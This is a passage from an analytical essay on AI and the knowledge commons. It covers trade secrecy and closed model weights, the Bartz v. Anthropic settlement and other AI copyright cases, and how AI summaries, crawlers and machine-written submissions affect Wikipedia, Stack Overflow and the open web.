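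The same reasoning limits what AI companies can claim for themselves. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (Elmahjub, 2025) argues that works belong in the public domain unless someone can show that an exclusive right brings a public benefit. Elmahjub thinks nobody can show this for the raw output of a model, and that copyright in such output would enclose the digital commons. US practice is largely consistent with this view. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* even though Jason Allen had revised his prompts more than 600 times. A company that wants to control what people do with its model's answers therefore has to rely mainly on contracts, as Celera did with its gene sequences.

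### Secret models and restricted outputs

In *The Third Enclosure Movement*, an abstract they label "very preliminary", Katyal, Morten and Dean trace a new enclosure to trade secrecy. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* gives the US definition of a trade secret as information that has economic value, that others do not generally know and cannot find out by proper means, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The owner never has to register or publish it. Katyal and colleagues say AI companies protect their code, system designs and training data this way.

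They argue that the damage then spreads. When companies train on openly available data and conceal what they make from it, the people who supplied the data respond with paywalls, stricter terms of service and instructions for web crawlers to stay away. These barriers also keep out researchers and the public, and the licences that replace open access could become an anticommons. As remedies, the authors suggest a version of fair use for trade secrets and rules requiring companies to disclose where their data came from.

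The first part of this argument is persuasive. Solow-Niederman (2026), in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, points out that OpenAI has called its training data public when defending its right to use them, and proprietary when refusing to disclose them. She thinks switching between legal arguments like this favours established companies. But secrecy is probably not the main reason websites are closing. Many of their owners object to companies using their work without permission or payment, and a published list of sources would not satisfy them.

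Contracts restricting the use of a model's outputs are a more direct parallel with Celera. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. It is awkward for a company to train on other people's writing without asking and then forbid others to train on its model's writing. The company can reply that its customers accepted the terms, whereas many of the web pages it copied came with no such agreement. That is a real legal difference, but it favours those who have lawyers to draft terms and can require users to accept them before getting access.

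The loss from closed weights is more like the loss from Celera's restrictions than the loss from a fenced pasture. Nobody used the weights before the company trained the model, so what people lose is the research and products that others might have built with them. Celera's terms reduced such work even though anyone could look at the data, and outsiders cannot even look at closed weights. But the incentive argument is stronger for a new model than for old books, because companies might not pay for the training if they had to publish the weights at once. That argument does not justify keeping the weights secret indefinitely, since Celera found paying customers even though everyone knew that its control would last only about two years.

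### Could anyone train a rival?

Defenders of the AI companies can answer that the sources are still there, so anyone may train a rival model on them. Celera's control over the genes it had sequenced ended in a similar way, when the public project sequenced them again. But that project was large and publicly funded, and no government has made a comparable commitment to reproduce each leading AI model and give it away.

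The cost of training rules out most people who might try. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and leading companies have since spent far more on computing. A university department without that kind of money gains little from a right to read the same web pages as these companies, much as a labourer who couldn't afford a cow gained little from a right to graze.

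The sources also differ somewhat. *Is Data Really A Barrier to Entry?* (2026), a paper from the Mercatus Center, discusses the US Federal Trade Commission's concern about the few firms that hold large stores of proprietary data. It also explains that developers improve models by having people rank the models' answers. A newcomer cannot collect those rankings from the open web, and each site that blocks crawlers leaves the newcomer with less data than earlier companies had.

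Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a better answer to the charge of enclosure. By late 2026 the best of them were only months behind the leading closed models. A university that could never train such a model can adapt one if it has the hardware to run it. If rivals keep publishing weights at this pace, a closed model gives its owner a temporary lead, like Celera's.

That depends on companies continuing to publish, and perhaps on their access to one another's outputs. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, had distilled OpenAI's models. If open models gain much from distillation, effective limits on access to outputs would slow their progress too. A company that publishes one model also has no duty to publish the next. Alibaba had released the weights of many earlier Qwen models, but it launched Qwen4-Max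 in November 2026 without releasing its weights.

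## Who gets paid when books train a model: Bartz v. Anthropic

In August 2024 three American authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for copying their books without permission. Andrea Bartz writes thrillers, and Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson write non-fiction. A year later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* calls the largest copyright settlement in US history. These authors had a right that a court would enforce, unlike someone who says that culture belongs to everybody.

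### Seven million pirated copies

Anthropic downloaded about seven million copies of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) in June 2021 and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) in July 2022, according to the Authors Guild's guide for writers, *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. It later bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, tore off the bindings and scanned the pages. The *Order on Fair Use* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the aim as a permanent "central library" of "all the books in the world". Anthropic chose books from this library to train its models.

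Anthropic's defence was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to be fair.

Judge William Alsup ruled on this defence in June 2025, before any trial. He found that training was highly transformative and therefore fair. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave its users copies of their books. Scanning the printed books was also fair, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed. He rejected the defence for the library Anthropic built from pirated books, because the company had not bought those copies.

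Alsup doubted that fair use would protect a company that pirated a book, even if it trained on the book immediately and then deleted it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows these lawsuits, quotes him calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing". He did not have to rule on that question, because Anthropic had kept pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them again.

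On this reasoning, a company can lawfully train on a book for the price of one copy. If it buys the copy second-hand, the author gets nothing from the sale.

### The settlement

In July 2025 Alsup let the three authors sue on behalf of everyone who held rights in the pirated books that met certain conditions, about 500,000 titles. US law normally allows damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without the owner having to prove any loss. For 500,000 titles, the range was $375 million to $75 billion. Anthropic had won on training, but it faced a trial over piracy that December, and an award near the top of that range could have ruined it. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which is about $3,000 a title, or four times the usual minimum.

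To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or ASIN (the product numbers that publishers and Amazon use). It also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either within three months of publication or before Anthropic downloaded it. Authors own the copyright in a book as soon as they write it, even without registration. But in the US, late registration usually rules out the fixed damages that made this case dangerous for Anthropic.

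Suppose two novels came out in January 2020, and Anthropic downloaded both from LibGen. One publisher registered its novel in March 2021, before the download, so the settlement pays about $3,000 for that title. The other registered in March 2023, within five years of publication but after the download, so its title receives nothing.

Authors often leave registration to their publishers. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes a novelist whose first publisher failed to register three of her books. She put her loss at $4,500. The same publisher was taking half of the money for two books it did register. The Authors Guild says Macmillan has offered to compensate authors whose books it failed to register, and hopes other publishers will do the same.

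For most books, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default. Self-published authors and those who got their rights back receive the whole amount. Textbook authors had no default split and had to base their claims on their contracts, although TAA's *Macmillan Adjusts Anthropic Settlement Allocation to 50 Percent for Educational Works* reports that Macmillan later accepted half. In September 2026 the Authors Guild found that some publishers had wrongly claimed 100% of the money for certain titles and were correcting their claims.

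Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that she rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too large. The authors' lawyers first promised payments by mid-November. Hershberger (2026) reports in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* that these would be about $2,203.56 a title. The administrators of the Anthropic Copyright Settlement then moved the date to the week of 23 November. They describe this first payment as about 70% of the total, which would make the full award about $3,150 a title. An author who shares equally with a publisher would get about $1,100 first and $470 later.

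If the author and publisher disagree about the split, they have to wait until they settle it or a court-appointed referee decides. Anthropic originally had until September 2027 to pay its last $450 million. But its stock market listing in November 2026 made the money due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), on the news page of a company that sells writing software.

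### The commissioners and the works list

The enclosure commissioners also compensated people who could document a claim by a set date. At Knaresborough they rejected claimants who had described their buildings incorrectly, and the settlement excludes books registered too late. In both cases, a person could miss out on compensation over a formality, even if they had lost as much as someone whose claim succeeded.

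Many of the seven million pirated copies were duplicates, and others may have been books whose copyright had expired, so comparing them with the 500,000 eligible titles does not show that more than nine in ten authors got nothing. The same problem arises with the rejected claims at Sedgmoor.

The settlement was more generous than enclosure to people who did not hold the full legal title. At Burton Latimer, a cottage's landlord received land for its common right, while the tenant who had grazed the cow lost the grazing. A publisher often legally owns the right to print a book, but Alsup also included authors who were still entitled to royalties. The settlement also pays the same amount for every book, so a little-read history earns as much as a bestseller, whereas enclosure commissioners gave the most land to those who already had the most.

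The administrators also searched for claimants, using addresses the major publishers supplied. By 19 March 2026, eleven days before the deadline, people had claimed 264,809 titles, or about 54% of the list, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). In many class actions, fewer than 10% of eligible people file claims.

People outside the list have different kinds of claim. A writer whose book is unregistered has a copyright and could still register and sue, but would have to prove an actual loss or the profit Anthropic made from that one book, and few could afford to try. Someone who wrote a forum post has a copyright too, but the post has no ISBN and did not come from a pirate library. Wikipedia's volunteers keep the copyright in what they write but license it for anyone to reuse. Nobody owns the folk tales, scientific discoveries and old books that all these writers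 drew on, so a claim to payment for them is as weak in law as Mary Houghton's claim to glean.

The Bartz settlement differs from enclosure in what the compensation was for. A plot given to a commoner at Barton compensated him for the permanent loss of his grazing rights. The authors gave up only their claims over what Anthropic had done with the listed books before late August 2025. They still own their copyrights and can sue if Claude reproduces their work. The settlement gave Anthropic no licence to train on their books in future.

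The Authors Guild notes that Alsup let the wider group sue over piracy only, so his ruling on training binds only the three named authors. Other members of the group could still argue in a new case that training needs their permission. The settlement therefore resembles damages for trespass more than compensation for enclosure. It is weak evidence that AI companies must pay for what they learn from books, since Anthropic could have avoided liability for piracy by buying copies.

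### Kadrey v. Meta and the flood of new books

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in the same federal district. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments", as quoted in Publishers Weekly. He said his ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

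The authors had argued that Llama could repeat passages from their books, but the model could produce only short fragments. They had also argued that Meta should have bought licences. Chhabria thought the second argument was circular, because authors can lose licence fees only if the law already entitles them to charge for training.

He thought market dilution was a better argument. A model trained on novels could let people produce so many new ones that human novelists sell fewer books, even if none of the new novels copies a sentence. He expected this to do little harm to famous authors but more to unknown ones. But he found that the authors had presented "no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" (quoted in Sookman 2025).

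Alsup had already rejected a similar argument. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, Chhabria quoted Alsup's comparison of AI training to "training schoolchildren to write well", which could also lead to a great many competing books. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person produce countless books in very little time.

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the copyright scholar Sag (2026) considers dilution a speculative, collective harm that is poorly suited to individual rights. The US Justice Department also rejected the theory. As Sag recounts, its lawyers pointed out that the young Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. They suggested that, on Chhabria's theory, she would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published a book. The EFF (2026) similarly argues in a court brief that copyright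 exists to prevent infringement and should not prevent creative competition.

These critics are correct that a novelist has no right to be free of competitors. But Chhabria was asking whether a company may copy protected novels for free to build a machine that produces competing ones. He was not proposing to ban the competing novels. Fair use is an exception to the author's control over copying, and one of its factors is the effect on the market, so it is reasonable to ask how much harm the copying does. Didion is a poor comparison because she could write only one book at a time.

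Dilution may be very hard to prove, however. Suppose a company trained a model only on licensed books and novels that were out of copyright, and the model wrote nearly as well. Novelists would lose about the same sales, though the company had infringed no copyright. To win, authors would have to show how many sales they had lost to the model's fiction and how much the protected books had improved it.

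Dilution would also harm novelists whose books no company had copied, just as enclosure in Weitzman's model lowers the earnings of workers who never used the common. Even if authors won a case on dilution, only those whose books the company had copied would receive damages.

### The law in December 2026

*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counted 138 lawsuits by the end of August. Alsup and Chhabria had both found training on books to be fair use, but their rulings do not bind other judges. No appeals court had decided the question for a generative model, which produces new text or pictures. Anthropic settled its case. The authors suing Meta had no early appeal on fair use, and a trial was due on other issues (Contreras, 2026).

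In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on Westlaw's summaries of court opinions, called headnotes. Ross's contractors had used thousands of headnotes to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a legal question with passages from the opinions, which were in the public domain. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case", since Ross had used Westlaw's material to build a direct competitor to Westlaw.

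Madigan, a lawyer at the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks the court's reasoning should worry generative AI companies (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. If that criticism is right, the ruling gives Westlaw some control over statements of public law, the kind of claim that worried Boyle.

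Ross's tool found existing passages and wrote nothing new. A chatbot that can write thrillers competes less directly with any particular thriller than Ross did with Westlaw. The ruling probably threatens AI companies more where a chatbot's answer replaces the source, as when someone reads its summary of a news story instead of visiting the newspaper's site.

News is central to the largest pending case, in which the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan. The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. In September, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. He had not ruled by 11 November, when Hendrix (2026) described the case in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

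Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders by then. Hollywood writers' and actors' unions supported the plaintiffs, as did the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The American Library Association and Authors Alliance supported OpenAI, so writers have organisations on both sides. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. The Justice Department, whose advice Stein is free to ignore, told him that training is fair use and that compulsory licensing would mainly subsidise "old mainstream media companies".

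Music publishers are suing Anthropic in California over song lyrics. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The following week, a judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs, though Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that the publishers may amend their complaint.

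The main British decision is *Getty Images v Stability AI*, from November 2025. Getty, a picture agency, dropped its claim about training because it could not show that Stability had trained its image model in the UK. The High Court then held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, but the judge let it appeal the ruling on the weights.

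A 2019 European Union directive lets companies copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. Research organisations can do this even if the owner objects. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg relied on these exceptions when it ruled against a photographer whose picture the non-profit LAION had downloaded to build a dataset.

A month earlier, a Munich court had ruled against OpenAI in a case about nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics. The court held that the model's weights contained copies of the lyrics and that the EU exception did not cover those copies. The London and Munich judges had different evidence, but they also seem to disagree about when a model's weights count as a copy.

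### Can individual rights support a collective claim?

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 novels and earns $10 million a year from the fiction it writes. Without the novels, the model could not write fiction and the company would lose the whole $10 million, but removing any single novel would leave the model practically as good and cost the company nothing. If each novelist can claim only what her own book added, the 10,000 claims together come to roughly zero.

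The flat payment in *Bartz* avoided this problem only because the authors' claims were about piracy, and the damages for pirating a book do not depend on how much the model learned from it.

Individual rights also bring the most money to whoever owns the most works. Under the default split, a publisher with rights in 10,000 of the listed titles would receive about $15.7 million, and an author with one title about $1,570. This may be fair, because the publisher helped produce all those books, but it is a poor way to share money with the public.

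A right to charge for training could concentrate the money further. Sag notes a market is developing for access to a few useful collections, such as Reddit. Reddit's users own the copyright in their comments, but Reddit controls access to the collection, so AI companies pay Reddit. Sag thinks licensing could never cover the trillions of tokens that a leading model needs. If so, a duty to license would leave most writers unpaid.

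Defenders of copyright can answer that three authors with ordinary copyrights obtained $1.5 billion, while no one has so far won money in court by arguing that AI companies owe humanity for its culture. The public kept Epping Forest only because the City of London had grazing rights there and could sue over them. Grazing rights were a poor way to express the public's interest, but it would have been foolish to tell the City not to sue for that reason.

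But the City's victory kept the forest open for everyone, while the *Bartz* settlement pays only people with rights in the listed books. A ruling that training needs permission would help other copyright owners, but the public would get no share of the payments. And if most judges follow Alsup and Chhabria, authors will have no enforceable right over training itself, only over piracy and outputs that copy their work.

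A better reply is that people can pool individual rights. No songwriter can monitor every radio station, so songwriters joined societies such as GEMA and its American counterpart ASCAP, which sell one licence for all their members' songs and divide the money. The members had to hold individual rights before they could pool them. Authors could do the same for training and agree among themselves how to share the value of a corpus, since no single book accounts for that value.

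Sag mentions ASCAP too, but objects that what works for millions of rights won't work for billions. That is a serious problem for the whole web, where many authors are anonymous and a typical comment would earn less than it costs to send the payment. It is less serious for books, since the *Bartz* administrators have matched hundreds of thousands of titles to their owners. A collecting society for book authors seems practical if the courts decide that training needs a licence. But it could not charge for books whose copyright has expired, and it would have no reason to pay Wikipedia's volunteers, who have given everyone permission to reuse their work.

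## What AI does to the sources it learns from: Wikipedia and the open web

Training on a Wikipedia article doesn't use it up, but AI could still wear down the volunteers and servers that the article depends on.

AI could damage Wikipedia by drawing away its readers. When a chatbot or search engine answers a question using what volunteers wrote, the person who asked doesn't visit Wikipedia, which leaves fewer readers who might fix a mistake or give money. Upkeep would then suffer, while the AI companies' crawlers (programs that copy web pages) add to Wikipedia's bills. The evidence is much stronger for the loss of visits than for the loss of volunteers.

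### Fewer visits

In 2024 Google began to show machine-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on a search result on 8% of the pages with a summary and 15% of the pages without one, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for the length and wording of the searches. Participants clicked on a source cited in the summary 1% of the time. However, the researchers did not check which searches produced a summary until April, and Google may not have shown the same pages in March.

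*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measured how Google's AI summaries affected visits to Wikipedia. Google made the summaries standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. The study compared visits from search engines to the English and German versions of about half a million articles, and to the English and French versions of a similar set. Over the rest of 2024, the English versions received about 5% fewer visits than expected from the German and French trends, a loss of roughly 100 million visits a month.

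Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If Americans accounted for the whole drop, their visits from search engines fell by about 13%. The estimate depends on the comparison used, and a shorter comparison with Japanese articles gave a fall of 16.5%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a fall of about 15%, apparently from an earlier version of the same study. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure.

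*Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) reports that human page views across all Wikipedias fell by 8% in 2025 and by 11.7% in the first five months of 2026. In May 2026 people viewed 12.4 billion pages, the fewest in any month since the count began in 2015. An 8% fall is at least a billion views a month, about ten times the loss that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured. Their estimate leaves out chatbots, most other languages and everything after 2024, so AI's full effect could be much larger, though nobody has shown that AI explains the whole fall.

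Wikipedia's readership was already failing to keep pace with the growth of the internet before chatbots. Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, wrote in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's volunteers, that page views fell by 9% between 2016 and 2025 while the number of internet users grew by 83%. He thinks that younger people prefer to scroll through short fragments, and that AI sped up the decline but didn't cause it.

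Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, found that views of 5,000 important articles in eight languages had fallen by 26% since 2016–19. Articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology lost between 43% and 85%, while those on people and places lost far less. This is roughly what we would expect if students and engineers now ask a chatbot instead. But English Wikipedia lost the least, about 15%, even though chatbots are especially good in English and many English speakers use them. Villa suspects that AI is the largest cause, but also points to social media, apps and changes in Google's rankings.

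### Fewer editors and donors

The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia each month, 7.7 million donate and 273,000 edit. About one reader in 200 donates and one in 5,500 edits. If 8% of readers left, and they had donated and edited at the average rate, Wikipedia would lose about 600,000 donors and 22,000 editors. The real loss is probably smaller, because people satisfied with a two-line summary were never very likely to become editors.

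The Foundation warned in October 2025 that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. The direct evidence on volunteers is weak so far. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compares articles that resemble ChatGPT's answers, and so would be easy for a chatbot to replace, with articles that don't. Among articles up to six months old, those that resemble ChatGPT's answers received about as many edits after its launch as before, while the others received more. ChatGPT may have prevented some growth in editing, but these results are not evidence that editing fell.

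Wikipedia's supply of new volunteers began shrinking well before ChatGPT was released. Henner reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37%. Wikipedia therefore depends more heavily on its existing editors, and losing more newcomers would do more harm now than it would have ten years ago.

The Foundation does not expect a quick recovery. It says nearly 90% of visitors have historically arrived through Google, and according to The Signpost (2026), it aims to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December.

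### What crawlers cost

Crawling is the closest parallel to overgrazing, because crawlers use up capacity that human readers need. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of programs that collect pictures for AI models (reprinted in The Signpost, 2025). Bots accounted for 35% of page views but 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve.

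The Foundation's slides, *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, explain the difference. Many people read the same popular pages, so the Foundation keeps copies on servers close to them. A crawler requests obscure pages too, and the main data centres have to supply those. Willison points out that Wikipedia offers its whole collection for bulk download, so companies could spare the Foundation much of this cost by using the downloads.

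Pew Research Center puts bot traffic to Wikipedia at more than 88 billion views in 2025. Crawlers that identify themselves have since fallen from about a quarter of the site's traffic in mid-2025 to 18.4% in March 2026. Smaller institutions have similar trouble. In *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a survey of 43 online collections, 39 reported a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those blamed bots gathering training data. Institutions with a bot problem were more likely to answer the survey, so the true proportion of collections affected may be lower.

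### Stack Overflow and Reddit

Programmers answer one another's questions on Stack Overflow, and AI companies trained their models on the answers. One study estimated that activity there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026).

The decline in questions was uneven. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and classified a sample by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. These are shares of a shrinking total, so they don't show that programmers ask more hard questions than before. The basic questions disappeared mostly from popular topics, where the site already had plenty of answers. Losing another basic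 question about Python does little damage to the archive, but answering such questions was one way beginners became contributors.

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) follows a sample of people who answered questions. Of the 7,308 who were answering before ChatGPT's release, 4,506 stopped, and only 611 new people started. Some would have left anyway, so we can't tell from these numbers how many left because of AI.

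On a smaller sister site for developers who use Ethereum, a blockchain, most of the experts had stopped answering before AI assistants arrived. According to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026), the most experienced users gave 53.5% of the accepted answers in 2020 but 10.9% in 2022. AI assistants could explain the later drop in questions, from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. The paper also reports that the typical wait for a first answer rose over that period from about three hours to almost thirteen.

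Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, give the best reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons. They compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical advice with 90 hobby communities, over the same months before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities did not fall, and the researchers could rule out any drop larger than 3.4%.

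They then repeated the calculation as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 66 earlier dates. These false dates often produced "effects" as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of community were already growing at different rates. Communities for idle curiosity, for example, shrank by 18% relative to the hobby groups after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been shrinking at that rate. The main comparison covers only the first six months, when fewer people used chatbots. It also doesn't show that the fall on Stack Overflow was an illusion, since programmers took up AI early and a chatbot can replace a coding answer more easily than advice from someone who has been through a divorce.

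### Submissions that volunteers have to check

Machine-written submissions, which Williams calls "slop spam", put a different strain on volunteers because a model can write one in seconds but a person needs time to check it.

Suppose a free-software project receives 20 code changes a month, of which 10 are useful, and each takes half an hour to review. Volunteers can check them all in 10 hours. With AI, the project receives 100 changes, of which 20 are useful. If the volunteers still have only 10 hours, they can check 20 changes, of which four will be useful on average. The project now receives twice as many useful changes but accepts fewer than half as many as before.

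Some projects have responded by discouraging outside contributions. In January 2026 the drawing-software project tldraw announced that it would automatically reject code changes from outsiders. That month, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used free data-transfer program curl, ended its rewards for reports of security flaws because so many were worthless and machine-written.

In August 2025, English Wikipedia let administrators immediately delete pages with clear signs that a language model wrote them and no one checked the text, such as references to sources that don't exist. Its editors have since told contributors not to use language models to generate new articles. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers soon after ChatGPT's release.

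Such bans are hard to enforce. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) tracks how often words that language models overuse appear on Stack Overflow and its sister sites. On the sites with the most code, deleted answers contained these words at nearly twice the rate of answers that stayed up, but moderators and users had deleted few answers overall. The words also became more common in answers by regular contributors, so excluding newcomers would not solve the problem.

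arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals review them, has tried a quota. From 1 October 2026 each person may submit only two papers a month. In "Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI", its staff described the limit as a stopgap. Moderators had been seeing more thin papers. The quota resembles Törbel's limit on cows, but Törbel also limited who could use the alp. A cap on each person cannot hold down the total if more people keep arriving.

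### How websites are closing

Website owners can list the crawlers they don't want in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, measured how quickly owners were doing this by studying C4, a large collection of web text that many developers had used for training. In one year, owners completely closed off about 5% of its text to AI crawlers. Among the most important and best-maintained sites, the figure was more than 28%.

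A site's robots.txt file can only ask crawlers not to scrape it. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites a report that 30% of all scraping ignores these instructions. The report came from TollBit, which has an interest in a high number because it sells publishers a way to charge bots. Still, when some crawlers ignore a ban, it puts the companies that obey it at a disadvantage.

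Site owners have therefore looked for stronger barriers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also introduced pay-per-crawl, which lets a site set a price and block crawlers whose operators don't pay. Sites now get fewer visitors for each page copied, which helps explain the demand. By Cloudflare's count, Google's crawler copied two pages for every visitor Google sent to a site in 2020, and 18 by mid-2025.

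Other sites sell access to their whole collection. Reddit made a licensing deal with Google in February 2024, reportedly for $60 million a year, and Stack Overflow made one with OpenAI a few months later. The people who wrote the posts had no claim on the money, just as the tenants at Burton Latimer had no claim on the enclosed land.

Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid service, began in 2021 with Google as its first customer. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation now charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows down certain scrapers. The articles stay free for anyone to copy, and customers pay for fast, reliable delivery. Charging for delivery seems right, since it is limited and costs the Foundation money to provide. But the fees are better suited to covering server costs than to making up for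 the loss of volunteers, whom the Foundation doesn't pay.

### Who loses when sites close

When websites restrict access to their content, small developers and university groups fall further behind the large AI companies, which can pay for access and already have copies of much of the older web. Restrictions have also hurt competition in ordinary search. In 2024 Reddit stopped search engines other than Google from showing its recent posts unless they made a deal with Reddit.

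Archives are also losing access to web pages. In August 2025 Reddit stopped the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, from saving much more than Reddit's home page. Reddit said AI companies had been using the archive to get around its rules. Future historians did nothing to cause this, but they will have fewer records of what people were discussing in 2025.

The closures also harm Wikipedia. Tarkowski and Valdelli point out that its editors need open sources to check facts, and a newspaper's paywall blocks them as well as the bots. Macpherson and Tumadóttir call such barriers "defensive enclosure" and use "extractive enclosure" for what AI companies do, including scraping and exclusive deals. "Extractive enclosure" fits exclusive deals better than scraping, because a scraped page stays open to everyone else, while an exclusive contract is meant to shut competitors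 out.

### Proposals to keep the web open

In June 2025 Creative Commons, the organisation behind the most common open licences, proposed a set of preference signals that a website could use to state the conditions on which AI developers may use its collection. One asks developers to credit the source, and others also ask them to support the people who maintain the collection, support the wider commons, or keep the resulting AI system open. Creative Commons presents them mainly as social norms, partly because a licence has little force where the law already allows training without permission.

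A company that ignores robots.txt has no obvious reason to honour a request for money. The signals may be more useful to owners who would otherwise have blocked every crawler because they had no way to allow access in return for help. The signals could also give lawmakers a standard to enforce later.

Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who work for the advocacy group Public Knowledge and for Creative Commons, go further. The principles they published in October 2026 are meant to preserve fair use and stop large AI developers and rights holders from making a deal that excludes everyone else. They want the developers and rights holders to change their behaviour, and policymakers to offer incentives or impose requirements where necessary.

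Tarkowski and Valdelli, writing for Wikimedia's Swiss branch, reject both closing the commons and trusting that reuse will do good. They want Wikimedia to negotiate terms with AI companies and help build publicly governed AI by 2030. Such AI would give Wikipedia its own route to readers, but building it would require far more money and computing power than maintaining an encyclopedia.

### What models give back

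Defenders of the AI companies can answer that shared knowledge exists to be used. Wikipedia's licence allows reuse, and page-view statistics don't capture the benefit to someone who gets a correct answer in five seconds. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that five billion people consume its content in some form, more than three times the number who read it on Wikipedia. That estimate is rough because it is based on an assumption that 90% of internet users do so, and it includes older kinds of reuse, such as ordinary search results.

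AI may even send people to some communities. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study in which Google's AI Overviews raised the number of comments by 12% in the Reddit communities that Google indexed, with no clear change in posts. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that Reddit benefited because the summaries link to it often. The summaries also cite Wikipedia often, but it lost visits, perhaps because a summary can replace an encyclopedia entry more completely than it can replace a discussion.

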